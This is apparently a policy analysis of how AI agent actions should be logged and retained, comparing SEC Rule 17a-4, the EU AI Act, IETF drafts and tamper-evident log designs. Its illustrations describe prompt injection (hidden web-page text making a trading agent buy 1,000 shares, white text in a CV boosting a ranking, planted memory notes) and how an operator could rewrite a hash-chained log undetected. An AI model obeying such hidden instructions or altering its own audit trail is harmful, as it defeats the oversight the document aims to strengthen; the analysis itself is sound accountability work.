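The SEC's draft required the audit trail to name the individual behind each change to a record. One commenter pointed out that automated processes often make these changes, so the final rule requires an individual's identity only "if applicable". The trail must still show when an automated action changed a record. But if an AI agent corrected the blotter, the rule doesn't explicitly require the trail to show which agent it was, which model version it ran on or who had instructed it. A regulator might ask for these details under a catch-all clause, which covers any other information needed to ensure that the record is authentic and reliable, but a statute on agents should list them explicitly.

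Storage systems must also automatically verify the "completeness and accuracy" of their own storage processes. This requirement is narrower than the completeness that auditors look for. The SEC wanted to ensure that the system captures all of each record a firm adds, so a trade that nobody entered would not trigger a warning.

The rule lets the firm choose its technology, so a hash chain would be acceptable as part of a system that met the test, but the firm would still need to be able to recover the original record. In 2001 the SEC issued guidance that found its storage rule consistent with E-SIGN, the federal act that limits how far agencies can dictate technology. That guidance still stands and is a useful precedent for anyone drafting a storage standard for agent logs.

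### When someone else holds the records

A broker-dealer that keeps its records with an outside company remains responsible for them. The company must also file a signed undertaking with the SEC. In the standard version, the company states that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promises to surrender them promptly on request, let SEC staff examine them during business hours, and supply true, complete and current copies.

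The SEC adopted this requirement in 1977 after finding that records were not always available when a broker-dealer or its service company was in financial difficulty. For example, a service company might refuse to hand over the records because the broker-dealer had not paid its fees.

Decades later, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that examines most broker-dealers, was still finding a version of the problem. Its staff told the SEC that some contracts let the record keeper delete records, typically for non-payment. The SEC responded that clauses allowing a record keeper to withhold or delete records for non-payment are inconsistent with the rule. If a record keeper deletes records too early, the broker-dealer has violated the rule, and the record keeper may be liable for aiding and abetting the violation.

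Industry commenters told the SEC that cloud companies could not honour the standard undertaking, because clients often encrypt their files and hold the only keys. The SEC accepted the point but noted that a cloud company can still block its client's access. The 2022 amendments therefore let such a company promise instead to help SEC staff reach the records, as far as it is able, and not to impede them. The promise must also cover access by a trustee appointed to liquidate the broker-dealer.

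The cloud version of the undertaking is available only if the broker-dealer has "independent access", meaning that it can open, show and copy the records without any action by the storage company. If the company must first decrypt them, it has to give the standard undertaking. Some model providers return encrypted reasoning to their customers. If the SEC treated that reasoning as a required record and the provider stored it, the broker-dealer could not read it without the provider's help, so the provider would have to promise the SEC true and complete copies. Providers would presumably resist, since they chose to encrypt the reasoning.

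Whoever stores the records, someone with access to the electronic system must give a separate undertaking to download records for regulators if the broker-dealer does not. Before 2022, that person had to be a third party. Firms objected that giving an outsider access to client data created a security risk, and the SEC proposed using a senior officer instead. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, replied that the third party gave regulators an independent way to reach the records if the firm failed to provide them. The SEC decided to allow either an unaffiliated third party or an executive officer, who can appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists but stays responsible for the undertaking.

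Either option helps if a firm fails financially and has too few staff left to answer requests, which is one of the SEC's examples. An executive is much less useful if management is trying to hide something, and NCC Group's objection still seems right in that case.

A firm that leaves the securities business must keep its records for the rest of each retention period. An agent's deployer could also close or change its business soon after an incident, but Section 12 has no equivalent provision.

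### Messages that never enter the system

All of these safeguards work only once a record is in the system. Broker-dealers must keep their business communications, so they archive company email and approved chat services. If an employee discusses a trade by text message on a personal phone, the conversation will be missing from the archive, however well the archive is kept. The industry calls this off-channel communication, and the SEC and FINRA have penalised firms for it. *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks*, by Global Relay, a company that sells message archiving, describes a year in which FINRA imposed considerable fines on multiple firms and individuals for failing to maintain records. Many of those cases involved off-channel messages.

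A stricter storage standard would not have helped in such cases. Write-once storage prevents anyone from deleting a message the firm has archived, and an audit trail reveals any change to it, but neither shows a message sent through another service. An investigator needs a record from elsewhere, such as the other person's phone, to find that message.

Agents create the same kind of gap. In Zhao's constructed case, the fourth email appeared in the mail gateway's records but not in the agent's signed log. An employee who pastes a customer's details into a personal chatbot account also leaves nothing in the firm's archive. Firms cannot easily stop employees from owning phones, but they can limit an agent to tools and accounts that keep a record. This works only as long as the agent has no other way to reach the outside world.

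### Are prompts and agent actions records?

FINRA has repeatedly suggested that firms log what their AI systems do, without saying that they must. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its December 2025 oversight report, reminds firms that its rules, including those on record-keeping, apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It says monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. For agents, it warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and says firms may wish to consider "how to track agent actions and decisions". Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the monitoring advice is much more specific than it was a year earlier.

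In January 2026, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, invited firms to describe how they were approaching AI agents, as InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported. He wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents had become a focal point in financial services.

The next oversight report appeared on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that a quarter of FINRA's member firms had by then reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA now warned that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that act with little or no human checking. It suggested detailed activity logs, narrow system access, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. These are still suggestions,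 and if firms followed the last one, it would prevent most of the incidents for which a log would matter most.

The SEC does not appear to have stated publicly whether prompts or agent actions count as records. The headline topics of its 2027 examinations were conflicts of interest and cyber risks, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

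That leaves firms to interpret a rule written long before language models existed. The rule is easier to apply to messages to customers than to internal use. Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025) explains that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or as another type of communication that firms must retain. Robert Cruz of Smarsh, an archiving company, discussed the uncertainty in *AI compliance* (2026), a podcast by Diana, Craparo and colleagues at the law firm Reed Smith. He said that people had been asking for two years what the obligations were, and whether using AI differs from a Google search. In September 2026, he thought the question was still open.

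Rule 17a-4 covers communications that the firm sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal memoranda. An employee's request that a model draft a recommendation for a customer closely resembles a note to a junior colleague, which the firm would have to keep along with the reply. On the other hand, a communication normally has a person at each end. If typing a request into software were enough, firms would arguably have to archive every web search and database query too. The comparison with a search is fair when someone asks a model to look up a fact, but much weaker when someone tells an agent to buy 100 shares for a customer, because that is an instruction to act for the firm.

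Even a generous reading of the rule would leave gaps in an agent's log. Suppose a customer emails a broker-dealer to ask for 100 shares. The firm's agent reads a web page about the company, with instructions hidden in the page's text, and buys 1,000. The firm must keep the customer's email for three years and the blotter entry for six. The page is the decisive evidence of why the agent bought too many shares, but the firm probably doesn't have to keep it, because the agent fetched it and nobody sent it to the firm. If the same hidden text had arrived in an email about the shares, the firm would have had to keep the original as a communication received.

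### Firms without a standing regulator

Most companies that use agents are not broker-dealers. The firm whose purchasing agent ordered 1,000 parts has no examiner who might ask for its logs, and its storage company has no authority to file a promise with. Some of Rule 17a-4 would still work for that firm.

The storage test transfers best to agent logs, because anyone with access to the system can apply it. A court's expert could change a test entry and see whether the firm can recover the original. The audit-trail option would probably suit ordinary firms better than write-once storage. LPL Financial, a brokerage, told the SEC that write-once systems are expensive to build and maintain, and that it expected audit trails to cost much less. A software vendor said products like its own typically keep such trails already. The requirement that firms can produce records in both human-readable and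 searchable formats would also be useful, since an agent's log can run to many thousands of lines.

Several of the custody terms could go into ordinary contracts. A deployer can insist that it owns the logs and that the storage company will hand them over on request and never delete them because of unpaid fees. A statute could make these terms mandatory and keep the deployer responsible whatever the contract says. No regulator is needed to define fixed retention periods or the duty to keep records after leaving the business, but someone would have to enforce them.

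The promises of access are harder to transfer because they need a recipient. A legislature could name the state attorney general, or let a court enforce the promises for people who suffered harm. It would also have to decide when the recipient may ask for records. SEC staff can ask for a broker-dealer's records at any time, which gives the firm a reason to check that its system works. A firm that expects nobody to look until after an incident could easily discover then that its logging had stopped months earlier. Requiring deployers to recover a sample log every few months, and to keep the result, would be a modest substitute for examinations.

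The list of named records would need the most rewriting. The SEC can require blotters because every broker-dealer buys and sells securities. Other firms use agents to order parts, answer customers, write software and tidy shared drives, and no list of business documents would cover all of that. A general law would have to name what agents have in common: the instruction, the tool call, its result, and any approval.

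## Laws that require AI systems to keep logs

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets logging rules for certain AI systems in any industry, rather than for a list of business documents, which could not cover everything firms use agents for. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies that sell and use them must keep the logs. But the rules do not start until December 2027, exclude most agents, and specify very little about what an agent's log must contain.

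### Building the log and keeping it

Article 12 is a design requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
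- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that a company cannot meet the "automatic" requirement by having staff write the records by hand.

Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent that reads applications, checks candidates' work history online and rejects the candidates it ranks lowest. One applicant hides an instruction in white text in their CV, and the agent ranks them first. Under Article 12, the provider should have built the agent to record events that help to identify such a risk. But explaining an incident is not one of the article's three purposes for logging, so the provider has some room to argue about how much detail the logs need.

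Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Under both, the retention period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article specifies when the six months begin, though presumably they run from when the system generates each log. Help Net Security puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

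Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the recruitment agent runs entirely on the provider's servers, the provider must keep the log and the employer may have nothing to keep. But many agents run on a model from a third company that is neither the agent's provider nor its deployer. If only that company can read the model's full reasoning, neither article clearly obliges anyone to keep a readable copy.

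Section 12(c) of UETA is stricter than the AI Act because a firm that leaves its records with someone else is still responsible if they are lost. Under the AI Act, an employer could argue that it never controlled a log left with its provider. The argument would be weak if the contract let the employer download the log at any time and stronger if it did not, so a careless deployer has a reason not to ask for download access.

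Both duties have a special rule for financial institutions whose internal governance is already subject to EU financial services law. These institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation they maintain under that law. A bank that uses an agent to score loan applications would therefore file the agent's logs with its other regulatory records, which could help an investigator because the bank's supervisor already inspects those records. This rule does not repeat the six-month minimum, so the retention period seems to depend on the financial rules.

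### Later dates and exempt systems

The logging duties would have started on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26(6).

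If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale. An employer could therefore start using a recruitment agent in 2029 and have no duty to keep its logs, if the provider sold the first copy in November 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

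How long agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design. Providers replace the underlying model often, and the replacement can behave quite differently even with the same harness and tools. If each replacement counts as a significant change, few agents will stay exempt for long.

For products, the Commission may also limit the logging requirement and the provider's duty to keep logs where other EU product law gives equivalent protection. The regulation moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

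### Which agents count as high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends, regardless of its autonomy. Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants, scoring credit applications, deciding who receives public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency calls. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The 2026 regulation narrowed this second category by excluding systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety.

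Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify for this exception, but an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. According to Help Net Security, the exception is hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself. That seems right for the recruitment agent, because it rejects people.

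The EU AI Act's logging rules do not cover the purchasing agent that ordered 1,000 parts, because buying supplies is not an Annex III use. They also do not cover an agent that deletes engineering drawings, writes software or buys shares for a brokerage customer. People who run an assistant for purely personal purposes are not "deployers" under the Act. The Act's categories reflect the harm an automated decision can do to the person it concerns, such as a rejected applicant, but an agent with access to email and payments can do a lot of damage without making such a decision.

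A user can turn a general-purpose agent into a high-risk system. If an employer uses an office assistant to rank job candidates, though it was not sold for recruitment, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The employer would then need software it did not write to keep a log that meets Article 12. The original provider must normally cooperate, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Providers of general assistants therefore have a reason to include this restriction in their terms.

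The original Act does not mention AI agents. The 2026 regulation added the term "Agentic AI" in one place, a list of technology codes showing which systems an assessment body is competent to examine. This addition does not affect what an agent must log.

### After a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Deaths and some other cases have shorter deadlines.

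The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the evidence an investigator needs to re-run an agent, such as the model version and the filter settings. The article does not expressly extend the storage period of the logs or require the provider to stop deleting them. If a serious incident comes to light five months after the agent's mistake, a provider that deletes logs at six months could delete the relevant ones a few weeks later. Regulation E, by contrast, requires a bank to keep its evidence for longer once it has notice of an investigation.

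The 2026 regulation partly fills this gap by letting the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. But the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It has power over deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If the employer had bought its recruitment agent from a model company, the AI Office could order the model company to keep its logs but would have to leave supervision of the employer to national authorities.

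*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) raises the further problem that a compromise triggers the duty to report only if it causes harm. An attacker who has taken control of an agent but has not yet hurt anyone has not caused a serious incident. The paper also notes that Article 73 has applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is hard to see what a provider would have to report before then.

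### No fields for tool calls, memory or delegation

*Beyond Predictable Paths* draws on input from 23 experts in industry and academia to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It notes that the Act's logging articles do not prescribe fields for tool calls, what an agent writes to its memory, or delegation, in which an agent acts for a person or passes work to another agent.

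Each omission could prevent an investigator from explaining an incident. Without tool calls and their arguments, the recruitment agent's log might show a ranking but not which websites the agent had checked. Without a record of the agent's memory, an investigator could miss a false note that an attacker planted weeks before the agent acted on it. A record of delegation would show whether the agent used a recruiter's own account or a separate one with wider access. Pustozerova and colleagues want the log to show the identity behind every tool call.

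They would also keep the model's full input in tamper-proof storage, because manipulated text may exist only briefly while the agent is working. They would record how much freedom the agent had in practice as well as by design. They warn that a log may record only that a user clicked on a certain part of a web page, when an investigator needs to know that the user clicked "approve".

The experts' list draws on experience and earlier research, but the paper does not test whether these fields would be enough to reconstruct an incident. It also leaves open how long before and after an incident logging should run, and how to reconcile such extensive logs with data protection law. The basic criticism is still correct, because a provider could read Article 12 carefully, log each ranking with a time and a model version, and reasonably argue that it had complied.

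The criticism of the six-month minimum is also fair, though slightly less damaging. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that logs may expire before anyone recognises a gradual compromise. Suppose someone plants a false note in the recruitment agent's memory in January and the agent first acts on it in September. A firm that keeps logs for only six months would have deleted January's by August. The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue that six months is too short for an agent with a lasting memory. But the firm would learn this only after the evidence had gone, and most firms will probably keep logs only for the minimum period.

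Lawmakers specified log fields for only one kind of system, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an online copy of the text, says these logs must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. These records would let an investigator check a wrongful match step by step. A list for systems that act through tools need not be much longer.

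Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs. Help Net Security's article, whose author is building a tool for signing agent logs, argues that a log someone could secretly alter has no value as evidence. That goes too far, since courts can admit ordinary business records and weigh their reliability. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by another tool developer on a Commission forum, reads Article 12 as requiring records that a stranger can verify. The text contains no such requirement, though it might be a good rule.

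### What the draft standards would add

There is a reasonable case for leaving the log fields out of the Act. Article 12 applies equally to a credit-scoring model, a medical device and an agent, and a field for tool calls would not apply to software that only reads X-rays. Parliament can also take years to amend a list. The introduction to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ISO/IEC's draft international standard on AI logging (ISO/IEC 24970), states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

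Under this approach, technical standards supply the detail. The European Committee for Standardization's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) sets out how to meet Article 12 and refers to the international standard. Companies do not have to follow it, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows that standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

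Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026, when Smith (2026) reviewed their progress in *Two standards, one architecture*. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. The European draft had just entered the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), lists 27 July 2026 as the enquiry's closing date. CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027, which would give providers about six months before the first logging duties apply.

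The drafts would improve on Section 12 in one important respect, because ISO/IEC 24970 requires logging functions to generate logs "accurately representing" the events they record. A false "approved by manager" entry would breach this requirement, whereas Section 12 requires only a faithful copy of the entry. Providers would also have to explain and justify how they chose which events to log, so an investigator could examine the choice.

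CEN's draft addresses part of the criticism about how long logs are kept. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. This is better than setting a fixed number of months, but it relies on the provider to predict how long a problem could go unnoticed.

The drafts are less helpful on what a log should contain. The ISO/IEC text lists communication between a system and its components, the use of stored or external data, and handoffs between AI systems only as things a log "can" include. Together, these come close to tool calls, memory and delegation. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, the required information is mostly about errors, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps, plus times and identifiers, and the standard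 imposes no fixed schema. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a CV may produce no error, because the software registers every step as successful.

CEN also defines traceability more narrowly than an investigator would. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The recruitment agent would pass because it was the right version and was ranking candidates, but the test does not require the log to show why it ranked one of them first. The draft also counts property damage as harm only if it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, so a purely financial loss would give a provider little reason to log anything.

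Open wording is sensible for a law that covers so many kinds of system, but for it to work, the standards would need to set a mandatory minimum for agent logs. ISO/IEC 24970 may be too far along to add one. CEN's draft was still open to comments in the summer of 2026, so it is the more likely place to add it.

### Logging, reporting and compliance documents in US law

US laws on AI more often require companies to report incidents or document their plans than to keep logs. For example, New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a law firm's monthly update. The firm that deployed the purchasing agent is not a frontier developer, and even if it were, an incident report is an account that someone writes afterwards. A duty to report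 without a duty to log can reward companies that record little, because they will discover fewer incidents to report.

The main kinds of duty differ in what they would leave for an investigator:

| Duty | Example | Who must comply | What an investigator would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a system that logs | AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic entries for events the provider judged relevant |
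| Keep the logs | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers, for logs they control | The same entries, usually for at least six months |
| Report incidents | AI Act, Article 73; New York's RAISE Act | Providers of high-risk systems; large frontier developers | A later account of what happened |
| Keep compliance documents | AI Act, Article 18; Regulation E | Providers of high-risk systems; banks | A description of the system, or proof of specific steps |
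| Keep business records | SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Trades and messages, but probably not the web pages an agent read |

Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market, but the log of what the system did may be deleted after six months. An investigator looking into a recruitment agent's decision more than a year later could read how the agent was supposed to work but find no record of what it did.

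None of the US laws in the table creates a general duty to log the actions of AI agents, and neither does UETA or E-SIGN. A narrower duty may well exist, because some of the more than 160 state AI laws in Orrick's tracker in January 2026 could require records of particular automated decisions. Those laws cover subjects from healthcare to government use. The bills Orrick highlighted that month dealt with other matters, such as chatbots in toys and children's chatbot accounts.

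Where no law requires a firm to keep its agent's logs, a version of Section 12 for those logs would have no practical effect. The firm in the purchasing case may have to keep the supplier's invoice for tax purposes, but it could delete the agent's log a week after the order unless a contract or a lawsuit required the firm to keep it longer.

A state could take the duty to log from Articles 12 and 26(6) of the AI Act, apply it to any agent that can spend money, send messages or change files for a business, and let Section 12 govern the stored copies. It would still have to specify which fields the logs must contain. It should also leave out the words that limit the duty to logs under the firm's control, or define control to include any log the firm could have obtained by contract. Otherwise a firm could use Section 12(c) to leave the log with its provider, and then argue that it had no log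 to keep.

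## Proposed formats for tamper-evident agent logs

Besides the fields a law requires, an investigator needs to know whether someone changed the log after the incident. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used open-source assistants, including OpenClaw, with recommended default settings wherever possible. They found that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. Acting as attackers with no direct access to the machine, they tampered with the log files of three of the four assistants.

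Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the agent's core software be able to write to the log, and that the log's storage be append-only or tamper-evident. Append-only storage, such as the write-once systems that broker-dealers use, prevents changes to existing entries. Tamper-evident storage allows changes but makes them detectable.

### A three-entry hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches a given fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces fingerprints of 64 characters. The examples below use made-up fingerprints of four characters.

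In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Part of the purchasing agent's log might look like this:

| Entry | What happened | Previous entry's fingerprint, stored in this entry | This entry's own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read the supplier's page | none | 4a1f |
| 2 | Agent ordered 1,000 parts | 4a1f | 9c3e |
| 3 | Supplier confirmed the order | 9c3e | 27b8 |

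The last column doesn't have to be in the log, because anyone with the entries can calculate it.

If an employee changes 1,000 to 100 in entry 2, the entry's fingerprint becomes d605, but entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 9c3e. Verification software recalculates the fingerprint, finds the mismatch and reports a break between entries 2 and 3. It cannot recover the original quantity, though SEC Rule 17a-4 would require a broker-dealer's system to do so.

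An employee who controls the whole log can hide the change. They replace 9c3e with d605 in entry 3, which changes that entry's fingerprint from 27b8 to 81fa. No later entry contains 27b8, so the log passes verification. If the log had thousands of later entries, a short program could recalculate them all. Signing each entry would stop the employee only if they could not use the signing key, and a firm often controls its own agent's key.

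The firm can solve this problem by giving a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest fingerprint, to another party such as its auditor. If the firm sent 27b8 to the auditor on the evening of the order, anyone who later checked the rewritten log would get 81fa instead and know that something had changed. Because each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it, one checkpoint covers the whole log up to that point. The auditor learns almost nothing about the log's contents from the fingerprint.

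A checkpoint does not protect entries written after it, reveal changes someone made before the firm sent the checkpoint, or show that an entry was false from the start. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, falsified records still passed verification.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete log format built on a hash chain. The August 2026 version is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Internet-Drafts expire within six months, and the IETF says in its standard notice to cite them only as "work in progress". They create no legal duty, and even a finished IETF standard binds a firm only if a law or contract adopts it.

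Each entry has 12 mandatory fields. Four identify the entry, the session, the agent and the agent's software version. Five others give the time, the type of action, its details, its outcome and how strongly the agent's identity had been verified. Two link the entry to the previous one, by identifier and by fingerprint. The last records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

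The format has seven types of action: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegation to another agent, escalation to a human, errors, and lifecycle events such as the start of a session. Tool calls and delegation are two of the things that Pustozerova and colleagues found missing from the AI Act. The format has no separate type for what an agent writes to its memory.

The timing field is new in this version. A log could conform to the previous version even if it recorded an approval after the payment had gone out. Developers who had built software on that version pointed out the gap. The software must now log refusals and escalations before anything happens. In systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, it must also log the authorisation decision before any action that moves money, sends a message or changes a database, and log the outcome afterwards. Logging the decision first is a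 good rule for any agent, because that entry would survive even if the agent crashed halfway through the action.

The format's main weakness for an investigator is that, to protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. The log holds only fingerprints of a tool call's arguments and of the tool's response. The purchasing agent's log would show that it had called the ordering tool, with a fingerprint in place of the quantity. In Sharif's example of a £500 payment, an optional cost field shows the amount, but nothing readable shows who received it.

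Fingerprints still have some use as evidence. If the supplier handed over the order exactly as the agent sent it, an investigator could calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log. An investigator who knew everything in the order except the quantity could try 100, then 1,000, and see which matched. A snooping employee could do the same, so fingerprints of short, predictable values protect privacy less well than they appear to. Nobody could guess the text of the supplier's page, so without a saved copy the hidden instructions would be lost. Sharif allows firms to keep the raw data in a separate system linked to the log, but does not require it.

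The strongest protections against rewriting are also voluntary. Signatures are optional. When a session ends, the firm "should" store the session's final fingerprint in a separate append-only system, but in IETF usage "should" marks a recommendation. An agent may write its own log if nobody outside the firm has verified its identity. For other agents, an independent recorder, such as a gateway, is only recommended. A firm could therefore follow every mandatory rule and still hold the only copy of a chain it can rewrite.

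These protections take too little time and storage to justify leaving them out. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing take about two milliseconds per entry, and that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day would need roughly four to seven gigabytes of storage a year before compression.

### Minimum audit fields in the IETF's agent identity draft

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with how an agent proves its identity and gets permission to use a service. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, now named draft-ietf-wimse-aims (AIMS), so it has more standing than Sharif's individual submission, though it is still only a draft.

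In the July 2026 text, Kasselman (2026) and five co-authors, who work for companies including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, require records good enough to reconstruct an agent's behaviour. Logs must be tamper-evident and must record at least:

- the agent's verified identifier
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the tool or resource it used
- the action it requested and whether the system allowed it
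- the time and an identifier that links related requests
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access or other corrective step, and its cause

These fields would help establish on whose authority the agent acted, but they omit the arguments of the tool call. If an agent emailed a confidential file to a stranger, the log could show that it had permission to send email and did so, without naming the recipient or the file. A regulator might argue that "action requested" includes the recipient, but a firm that had logged only "send email" could reasonably reply that the list does not mention arguments. The minimum fields also omit what the tool returned, so the log would not include the supplier's page. The deployment's own security policy sets how long to keep the logs.

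The draft handles approvals better. The agent has to obtain a matching permission from the server that issues permissions, because a user's click in the agent's own window is not enough to authorise an action. This addresses the unsupported click in Zhao's constructed case.

AIMS leaves the record's format to implementers, and a separate IETF draft proposes a signed record of each authorisation decision. Another Internet-Draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), covers auditing what agents do on behalf of users, organisations and services. It notes that existing auditing mechanisms often capture isolated system events.

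### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a recorder that keeps much more of what an investigator needs. Each entry can hold eight kinds of information:

- the tool call the model proposed, with its arguments
- the rules that checked the proposal, and their verdicts
- any human approval, including what the approver saw
- the command that the software actually ran
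- the result
- the sources the agent had consulted
- fingerprints of the agent's software and tools
- any other agent that had delegated the task

Recording the proposed call separately from the command that ran would show whether a fault in the harness had turned an order for 100 parts into one for 1,000. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out reasoning traces because they vary between providers and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them.

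The recorder puts every entry into a hash chain and groups the entries into batches, of 100 in most of the tests. It uses a Merkle tree to combine the fingerprints of a batch's entries into one, which it links to the previous batch. It then publishes the result as a checkpoint on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The tree lets an auditor confirm that one entry belongs to a batch without seeing the others. The contents can stay encrypted elsewhere with a separate key for each entry, so a firm could show an investigator three entries out of a thousand. This would reduce the conflict between a logging duty and the privacy of everyone else in the log.

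On simulated workloads, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an entry, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one entry in 100 took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software was closing a batch. Based on measured blockchain usage and assumed prices, checkpoints for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

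Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The table shows how often verification detected each kind of tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and batches | With public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second, internally consistent version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

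The chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later entry existed to expose them. The last row matters most for a law on agent logs because an operator who rewrites the chain produces a second consistent version, which only the outside checkpoint revealed. These percentages mostly confirm that the software works as expected from the mathematics, and they do not show how often real tampering would be detected.

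Another test supports using separate, named fields instead of free text. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 results, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured field returned just the correct one. The advantage would probably be smaller in a real investigation, because the researchers wrote the queries and planted the failures themselves, and they compared the recorder with plain logging rather than a commercial audit system.

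The recorder is not designed to guarantee a complete log. If an action bypasses it, no entry exists, and if someone suppresses an entry before it joins the chain, no one can detect the gap from the log alone. The firm also still needs to keep the log itself, because a public checkpoint proves that a log existed but cannot be used to recover its contents.

### What existing logs leave out

| | Agent Audit Trail | AIMS minimum | Agent Flight Recorder |
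|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call's arguments | Fingerprint only | Not listed | Yes |
| Tool's result | Fingerprint only | Not listed | Yes |
| Model version | Optional | Not listed | Not listed |
| Reasoning trace | Optional fingerprint | Not listed | Excluded |
| Outside checkpoint | Recommended | Not specified | Built in |

None of the three requires the model's version, which both investigators and courts may need.

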